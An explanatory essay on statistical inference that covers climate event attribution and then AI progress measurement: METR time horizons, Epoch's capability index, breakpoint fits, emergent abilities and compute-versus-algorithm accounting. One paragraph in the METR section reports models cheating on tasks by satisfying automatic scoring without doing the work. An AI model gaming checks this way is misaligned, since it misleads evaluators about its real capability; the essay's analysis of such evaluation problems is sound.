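The regression is less vulnerable to circular reasoning because the observations determine the scaling factors. If a model predicts strong greenhouse warming but the predicted pattern is absent from the record, the scaling factor β will be near zero. We also know from laboratory measurements, not from the temperature record, that carbon dioxide absorbs and emits infrared radiation. As with the thermometers and the melting point of lead, using a theory is harmless if it doesn't depend on the result in question. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that more carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere, before anyone had a stratospheric record long enough to tune a model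 to.

Observations can also contradict the models. Mitchell and colleagues reported that models predicted faster warming several kilometres up than satellites or weather balloons had measured. The sixth report still found that most models overestimated warming in this part of the atmosphere in the tropics.

Scaling a pattern can only correct its size. If a model puts the warming in the wrong places, or if two fingerprints are nearly the same, the scaling factors may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this, and also acknowledged that no finite amount of data could exclude every conceivable explanation. Someone who believes in an undiscovered cause would still have to say what pattern it should produce and explain why greenhouse gases did not have the effect that physics predicts.

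### Attributing a single event

In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen applied attribution to one event, the European heatwave of the previous summer. They simulated the climate with and without human influence and concluded that people had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer. Studies of this kind compare p₁, the yearly probability of an event at least as extreme in today's climate, with p₀, its probability in a climate without human influence. If p₁ is 1 in 50 and p₀ is 1 in 200, then

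p₁ / p₀ = 4,

so the event has become four times as likely. *Multi-method event attribution* (2026) contrasts this probabilistic approach with the storyline approach, in which researchers take the event that happened and simulate how it would have unfolded in a different climate.

Neither method requires a detected trend in such events, and often no trend could be detected. In RealClimate (2025), a hurricane specialist points out that most of a region's long-term damage comes from events that happen there less than about once in 50 years. Suppose that a once-in-50-years storm became twice as frequent halfway through a century of records. We would expect one storm in the first half and two in the second, but there is still about a 39% probability that, by chance alone, the second half would contain no more storms than the first.

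In *A Takeover of the IPCC* (2025), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that climate change means a change in the statistics of weather over decades, so scientists should detect such a change before they look for its cause. He adds that for most kinds of extreme weather, the IPCC has neither detected a change nor attributed one to a cause with high confidence, and does not expect to for most of them this century. He thinks that event attribution is a way around this failure to detect trends.

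Pielke makes a more fundamental objection in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* (2025). Weather is chaotic, so a small change in the atmosphere leads to completely different weather within weeks. A study of Hurricane Dorian concluded that climate change had strengthened its heaviest rain, but Pielke replies that without human influence there would have been no Dorian in 2019. He compares the study to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married someone else.

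Pielke also says this research exists to support lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. When a panel of the US National Academies began to review event attribution in 2024, he accused the Academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation", according to SEEC's *New climate report adds fuel billion dollar legal fight* (2026). The panel's report, published in July 2026, supported the method for some kinds of event. Like Fisher's links with the tobacco manufacturers, the researchers' motives are a reason to check their work carefully, but they can't make the argument wrong.

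Members of the panel answered the general criticism in Science 2.0's *How Do Scientists Know Climate Change Made A Heat Wave Worse?* (2026). They say that attribution studies estimate how a storm would have differed, or how likely one like it would have been, without the extra greenhouse gases, not whether climate change caused it. This answers Pielke's point about chaos for the probabilistic method, which concerns a class of events and doesn't need Dorian to exist in both climates. Doctors reason in the same way about smoking. Doll and Hill's heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers, so about 23 in 24 of their lung cancer deaths were in excess of the non-smokers' rate, though no doctor could say which. Chaos is a better objection to the storyline method, whose results hold only for a storm that researchers have assumed would form in both climates.

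The lack of a trend is a separate issue. Gavin Schmidt (2022), in *Watching the detections*, argues that detection and attribution use fundamentally different frameworks and that people should not conflate them. Earlier guidance in Stocker and colleagues described an indirect route. Even if researchers cannot detect a change in rare heatwaves, they have grounds to expect more of them if they can detect a rise in average temperature and attribute it to people. The guidance adds that the argument will generally be no stronger than its weakest step.

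Skeptical Science's *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* adds that claims about undetected trends often misread a table in the sixth report. The table shows when a change will emerge, meaning it becomes larger than ordinary variation, and researchers can detect a change long before that. For example, suppose average yearly rainfall rises by half its year-to-year standard deviation. With 50 years of records before the rise and 50 after, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The rise is then 2.5 standard errors, enough to detect, although most years would still look normal. Pielke is still right about several kinds of event. The sixth report assigned low confidence to long-term trends in tornadoes and in the number of hurricanes, though it did find more extreme heat, and heavier rain over most land with good records.

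When no trend is visible, an attribution depends heavily on the model, and the historical record provides little evidence for correcting the model if it is wrong. The result therefore deserves confidence only if scientists have tested the relevant physics in other ways. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports that the National Academies panel had most confidence in studies of extreme heat and cold, and of other events that a warmer atmosphere strongly affects, such as heavy rain over large areas. It had least confidence where records are short and where events, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, depend on small-scale processes that global models represent badly.

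Floods in Pakistan fall between these extremes. In August 2025 World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme events soon after they happen, reported that the heaviest 30-day rainfall in its study region had become about 22% more intense. Pielke contrasts this with a study of rivers, which found that the highest yearly flows had fallen at more places than they had risen, and calls the claims "impossible to reconcile". But rain can become heavier while dams, irrigation or less snowmelt reduce river flow, so both findings could be true. He also cites simulations in which more carbon dioxide slightly reduced Pakistan's rainfall, though not by a statistically significant amount. These simulations are a bigger problem for the attribution, because World Weather Attribution expects heavy rain to increase as the planet warms. To settle that disagreement, researchers would need not only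 more measurements of past rainfall but also to find out which models represent the monsoon correctly.

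## AI benchmark series: has progress sped up?

Two series of measurements suggest that AI models began to improve faster in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one index. Both groups use a statistical model to infer ability from test results, so a change in the trend could come from the AI models, the tests or the statistics.

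### Task length as a scale

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The version that METR (2026) released in January uses 228 tasks, mostly in programming and machine-learning research. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest more than 20 hours. Researchers time skilled people on many of the tasks and estimate the times for the rest. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

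METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to each model's passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to read as odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β.

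Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model's odds of success are even on a one-hour task, 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task, so it has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A 50% horizon of an hour does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do half of all the jobs that take people an hour.

If horizons double at a constant rate, their logarithms form a straight line when plotted against release dates. In March 2025 METR reported that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 version gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since the start of 2024.

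### Comparing models that never took the same test

No ordinary benchmark can cover several years of progress. If it is easy enough for the models of 2022 to score some points, those of 2026 get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore joins about 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It assumes that

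expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose α is 0.2 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the older one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on it, which puts B 10 points above A. B scores 50% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark is 10 points harder. Model C has never taken the older benchmark but scores 73% on the newer one, which puts it 5 points above B and 15 above A.

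METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR can time people doing the tasks, while Epoch has to infer difficulty from the AI models' scores.

The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new benchmark results can change the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in Epoch's December 2025 table but trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in the September 2026 table.

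### A bend in 2024

For its first test of acceleration, Epoch AI used scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and kept the 17 data points at which the best score rose. It fitted a straight line to these, then a line with a single bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date, or breakpoint, was 8 April 2024. On this line, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint and 15.5 after.

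A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the size of the bend can be zero. Even if progress had been perfectly steady, random scatter would usually make some bend fit slightly better. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter, the number that a fit is free to choose. Two common scores are

AIC = misfit + 2k

BIC = misfit + k ln n,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of points. Lower scores are better. With 17 points, each parameter costs 2 on AIC and about 2.8 on BIC.

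| | Straight line (k = 2) | Line with one bend (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bend reduces the misfit by 9.2, which is more than the penalty for two extra parameters on either score. Epoch converts the difference in BIC to a Bayes factor of 5.7. This factor multiplies the prior odds, so someone who thought a bend 50% likely should now think it about 85% likely. That is fairly good evidence, but far from conclusive.

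Epoch also resampled its data 2,000 times, with some models repeated and others missing each time. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the breakpoint is March 2023 to August 2024. Every fit used for these intervals includes a bend, so they estimate the bend's size and date assuming there was one.

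METR's series gives a similar result. One analysis removed a random fifth of the leading models, refitted both lines, and repeated this a few thousand times. BIC clearly favoured the bend overall. Half of the estimated breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th to 95th percentiles ran from January 2023 to May 2024, so leaving out a few models can move the bend by more than a year. Epoch's fit to METR's older estimates put the bend in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

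The date matters for connecting the bend with an event. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Some of these estimates put the bend before that release and others after it.

### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line may beat a straight one even if neither describes the trend well. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, where y is the score and t the time in years:

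| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined | At most one bend |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration when p > 1 |
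| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress speeds up in proportion to its own rate |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers fitted these to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a measure they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one they built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

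They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the ECI, they started with the models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves and measured each one's prediction error over the next six months. They then added the next model and repeated the process. This test replaces a penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits random scatter will usually predict badly.

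More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the best available score for every day, one by holding it level until the next record and the other by drawing a line between records. The researchers also dropped single models or blocks of days to see whether the winning curve depended on them.

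The ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, however the researchers prepared the data. The reasoning split predicted best across the three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. The shape matters for forecasts because a hyperbola and a line with one bend can agree closely over three years and then diverge widely.

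WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not recently trained their models for such conditions. But the series contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss an acceleration. The result is therefore only weak evidence that progress on WeirdML V2 stayed steady.

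### When METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to new testing software. The estimated horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 then moved in opposite directions, although the models had not changed.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | 26 times | 61 times |
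| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes. The speed-up appears in both versions, because the doubling time since 2024 is shorter than the one since 2023 in each column.

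Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. The shallow curves raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated the trend. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at recent rates.

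Oddly, passing more tasks can lower a model's horizon under this method. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it failed a few tasks that take people only minutes. If all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes became passes, its horizon would fall to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it drops below 50% at a longer task length.

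METR tried several other reasonable choices, most of which lowered the estimates for recent models:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% higher or lower for others |

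The suite has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It found that about 80% of its researchers' time estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. Tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, which makes the models that pass them look stronger than they are.

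About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have seen them during training. Without these tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of task, and that a few tasks can make a large difference.

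Errors of this size don't remove the speed-up. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes with only private tasks and a correction for errors in the human times. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 822 days later. Growth from 3.6 minutes to 12 hours is 7.6 doublings, or one every 108 days. Growth to 5 hours 20 minutes is 6.5 doublings, or one every 127 days. Both doubling times are well below the 196 days for METR's full series since 2019, even though that series includes the recent fast years.

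Cheating, where a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended, is a bigger problem. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of progress. METR can't resolve this by collecting more attempts, because it first has to decide what counts as a pass.

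### Marks that may not be evenly spaced

Suppose the marks on the river gauge get closer together above 140 cm. A river that rises steadily will appear to rise faster once it passes that height. A second gauge will show the same apparent acceleration if the same person painted it.

Critics of both AI series make a similar objection, that AI capability has no known natural unit. The ECI gets its spacing from the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. If any rescaling that keeps the models in order is allowed, some rescaling will always turn a bend in the trend into a straight line.

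Hours of human work are a real unit for measuring tasks, but they don't measure the ability to do them. On METR's January scale, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. Hardly anyone believes that the step between these two versions was larger than all the progress in AI before it, as it would be if ability were proportional to hours.

The objection also affects how much the two series support each other. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the same time. If steady progress produces faster gains on the newer and longer tests, both series would bend in 2024 without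 any change in the pace of progress. The two bends would then be the same artefact, and their agreement would not be evidence that progress sped up.

Epoch and METR each offer a partial answer to this. Epoch estimates α separately for each benchmark, which corrects for sharper tests as long as the curves have the same shape. METR reports that leaving out its very short tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%. If this also holds for the older models, the join between the two sets cannot explain most of the bend in METR's series.

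If the index has come to depend more on mathematics and coding, it will rise faster when models improve mainly in those subjects. Wicherts and colleagues found the same kind of unevenness in IQ tests, where scores on some parts rose more than general ability could explain. Progress may have sped up only where companies concentrated their training, or the trends on the other measures may have steepened because their tests changed. WeirdML V2 can't show which explanation is right, because its steady trend fits both.

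### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had already argued about whether a sudden change came from the models or from the scoring. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) traced most of these jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, that chance rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden new ability when only fully correct answers count.

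"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed cases of sudden new abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose much more smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

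Later work found that this doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by how well they predicted text during training. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the models' predictions reached a certain quality, even with metrics that gave partial credit. The all-or-nothing score can also be the one that matters, since an invoice with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong.

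Time horizons have a similar property. If a task consists of one-minute steps and a model completes each with probability 99%, its chance of finishing falls to 50% after about 69 steps. If the probability rises to 99.5%, that point comes after about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so task length can grow exponentially without any explosive change in the model.

### Which claims of acceleration survive?

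The best-supported claim is that leading models have improved faster since about 2024 on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. The speed-up appears in several measures and under several ways of fitting them, although the measures share some weaknesses. Epoch's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times is a fair guide to how uncertain the size of the speed-up is. Nobody has the scale of general ability needed to show that AI ability in general is growing faster.

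It is a separate claim that progress is still speeding up, and the public data don't clearly support it. In data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Its line for non-reasoning models, which runs from March 2023 to February 2025, rises by 6. So the rate is higher than before but has been roughly constant for two years, at least for released models. (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports a further acceleration on Anthropic's own index, in an assessment that included unreleased models.)

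METR's latest update gives a similar result with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evaluations of public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is between the 89 and 131 days that METR gave in January for different starting dates. The growth is still exponential, but these figures do not show that the doubling time has become shorter.

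The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models were weak at such work in 2026, but they could still have been improving quickly. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would need results from earlier models on the same tasks.

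Evidence from ordinary work gives less support for a general acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's figures on its staff's use of AI for research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and staff may have given better models messier work, which would hide some improvement. But these were jobs that people needed done, and many had no automatic check. Until similar figures cover several years, nobody can tell whether progress on that kind of work sped up in 2024.

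## What produced the AI trends: compute, algorithms and reasoning models

The obvious suspect for the acceleration of 2024 is the reasoning model. But OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, about five months after the trend seems to have steepened. (The best-fitting bend in Epoch's index and the median estimate from METR's time horizons both fall in April.)

A cause can't come after its effect, but the breakpoints are too uncertain to rule out reasoning models as the cause, and one of the fits in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the breakpoint in October, after the release. Companies also try out new training methods for some time before they sell a product that depends on them, so a technique can start to matter before the public gets it.

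The scores of ordinary models are a better reason to doubt that long reasoning did everything. In Epoch AI's data, the best score by a model without it rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024. By the end of February 2025 it had reached 137.6, a gain of 10 points in under 11 months. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 a year that reasoning models have managed since. (Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for ordinary models is the slope of a single line through the whole period.)

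This comparison has weaknesses. The flat stretch begins with GPT-4, whose true score could be anywhere from about 121 to 130, and anyone who chooses the dividing date after seeing the scores can easily find a bend. But if progress in ordinary models did speed up in the spring of 2024, something other than long reasoning, such as better training data, must be part of the cause.

### Three changes in the same few months

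The term "reasoning model" covers several changes. Companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They let models use more inference compute, the computation a model performs while it answers. Models also began to produce reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which they work through a problem. Epoch AI notes that these changes came over the same few months, so its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean.

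Suppose that all three doubled over six months while scores rose by 6 points. Reinforcement learning might have produced all 6 points, or each change might have produced 2. Both accounts fit the scores perfectly. If all three double again in the next six months, both accounts will fit the new scores equally well, so more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

When two possible causes overlap, climate scientists look for places where they should have different effects. In AI, reinforcement learning should help most on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and the three measures on which Epoch found an acceleration consist mainly of such tasks. However, companies may also have improved their data and tools for mathematics and programming, so this pattern only slightly favours reinforcement learning over the alternatives.

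Comparing models that differ in only one way is more informative, and a few pairs come close to this. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary model V3, and R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index against 133.1 for V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair. At 14 points a year, these gaps equal about five or six months of progress.

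R1 differs from V3 in both its training and the amount it writes, so these pairs show that the two changes together improve performance, but not which one is responsible. The pairs also explain a one-time jump better than a faster trend. On Epoch's fitted lines, reasoning models were about 5 points ahead of ordinary models in September 2024. If the line for ordinary models had continued at its old slope, the lead would have grown to about 18 points by June 2026. A single switch to reasoning could account for the first 5 points, but the other 13 require something that kept increasing, such as the amount of reinforcement learning.

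A fuller experiment would start from one base model and try every combination of the changes. The following scores are invented:

| | Short answers only | Long reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reinforcement learning | 130 | 131 |
| Extra reinforcement learning | 132 | 138 |

The two changes add 8 points together but only 2 and 1 separately, so 5 of the points come from the combination. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on the other change, since it added 2 points to the model with short answers and 7 to the one with long reasoning. To separate the effect of inference compute from that of long reasoning, researchers could also let the model give many short answers and take the most common one.

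Even this would show only what each change did to one model. To explain the trend, researchers would also need to know how much companies increased each factor between 2023 and 2025.

### How much was compute and how much was algorithms?

A broader way to explain progress divides it between training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute. Their product is called effective compute:

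effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Since the two growth rates multiply, researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum that they can divide into shares:

compute's share = ln(growth in compute) / [ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)].

If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times, and compute's share of that growth is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. If efficiency grows 6 times a year, compute's share is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 6) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.79), or 47%. Doubling the efficiency growth rate therefore changes which of the two contributed more.

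Estimates of how quickly AI models have become more efficient vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become 2.83 times more efficient each year, for a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch's index and found higher rates, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons to estimate a gain of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. If compute grows 5 times a year, that interval implies that compute's share of progress is between 31% and 71%.

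The highest estimates, about 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, instead track the smallest amount of training compute that has reached a given benchmark score, so they show how quickly others catch up with the leaders. Catching up can be easier than leading, because a company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Developers may also have trained newer models more on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. And a reasoning model can reach a given score with less training by shifting some of the computation to inference. The 2024 estimate leaves out most of these effects because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

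These shares don't measure what would have happened with less compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so with less of it, efficiency would probably have grown more slowly too. Compute would then be responsible for more of the progress than the 59% attributed to it.

### Taking the innovations out again

Efficiency in this accounting is whatever compute does not explain, so the label "algorithms" does not identify which algorithms are responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then replaced one of its modern parts with an older version and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. If the model needs 1.5 times as much compute without the modern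 part, that part provides a 1.5-fold efficiency gain.

They tested, for example, different ways of representing word order and of adjusting the network after each error. Most parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's, gives 21.7, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

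Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The LSTM fell further behind the Transformer as the models improved, needing about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. An advantage that grows with scale can become very large. If a method makes training 5 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ calculations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it makes training 320 times as efficient at 10²².

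They extrapolated their results to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any size | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The balance between size and data matters because a company with a fixed budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. An influential 2020 study recommended training large models on too little text, and a 2022 study corrected it. The mistake wastes more as the budget grows. The first two changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain, but both help small models much less. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ calculations, all the algorithmic progress of the decade may have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from hardware.

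This complicates the division between compute and algorithms. If a company trains Transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else, their efficiency relative to LSTMs will keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a rise of about 63% a year for one modern kind of Transformer. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their relative efficiency does not grow. A claim about the speed of algorithmic progress therefore needs a stated baseline.

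The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measured figures. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the 2023 budgets were many thousands of times larger than such a model needs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% in each direction, the same two changes still explained most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and the LSTMs might have done better with similar effort. The study also included no experiments on data, which may have improved more than the published estimates suggest.

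The experiments cover innovations only up to 2023, so they can't explain the acceleration of 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals about 17 months of growth, but reasoning also requires much more computation whenever the model answers.

### Why do models fail more often on longer tasks?

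Compute and algorithms might explain why models improved, but not how an improvement lets a model complete longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple mechanism. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls with task length in the way that radioactive atoms decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, H:

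P(success) = 2^(−t/H),

where t is the time a person needs. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of the two-day ones. The horizon at any other success rate p is

H × ln p / ln 0.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 59, or 19 minutes, and METR measured about 15. The formula predicts a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

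The chain of one-minute steps in the last section would produce this pattern if the agent rarely recovered from mistakes. More compute or better training could then lengthen horizons by making each step more reliable, and horizons at every success rate would double at the same pace. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, as Ord's mechanism predicts. But any mechanism that stretches the whole success curve by the same factor would produce the same result, so this is weak evidence for a constant failure rate.

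The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is a better test. Ord's formula makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, while METR found it was between a sixth and a quarter as long. The difference matters for anyone who needs reliable work. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR's logistic curve gives about three and a half minutes if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

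In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the success curves cannot support this conclusion either, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, while the failure rate stays constant within each kind.

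| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant rate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% | 4% |

The last column shows what would happen if every task had the same failure rate and the agent completed 45% of one-hour tasks. The average falls much more slowly than this because, after the first hour, few of the successes are on hard tasks and most are on easy ones. This makes the agent seem to become more reliable. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

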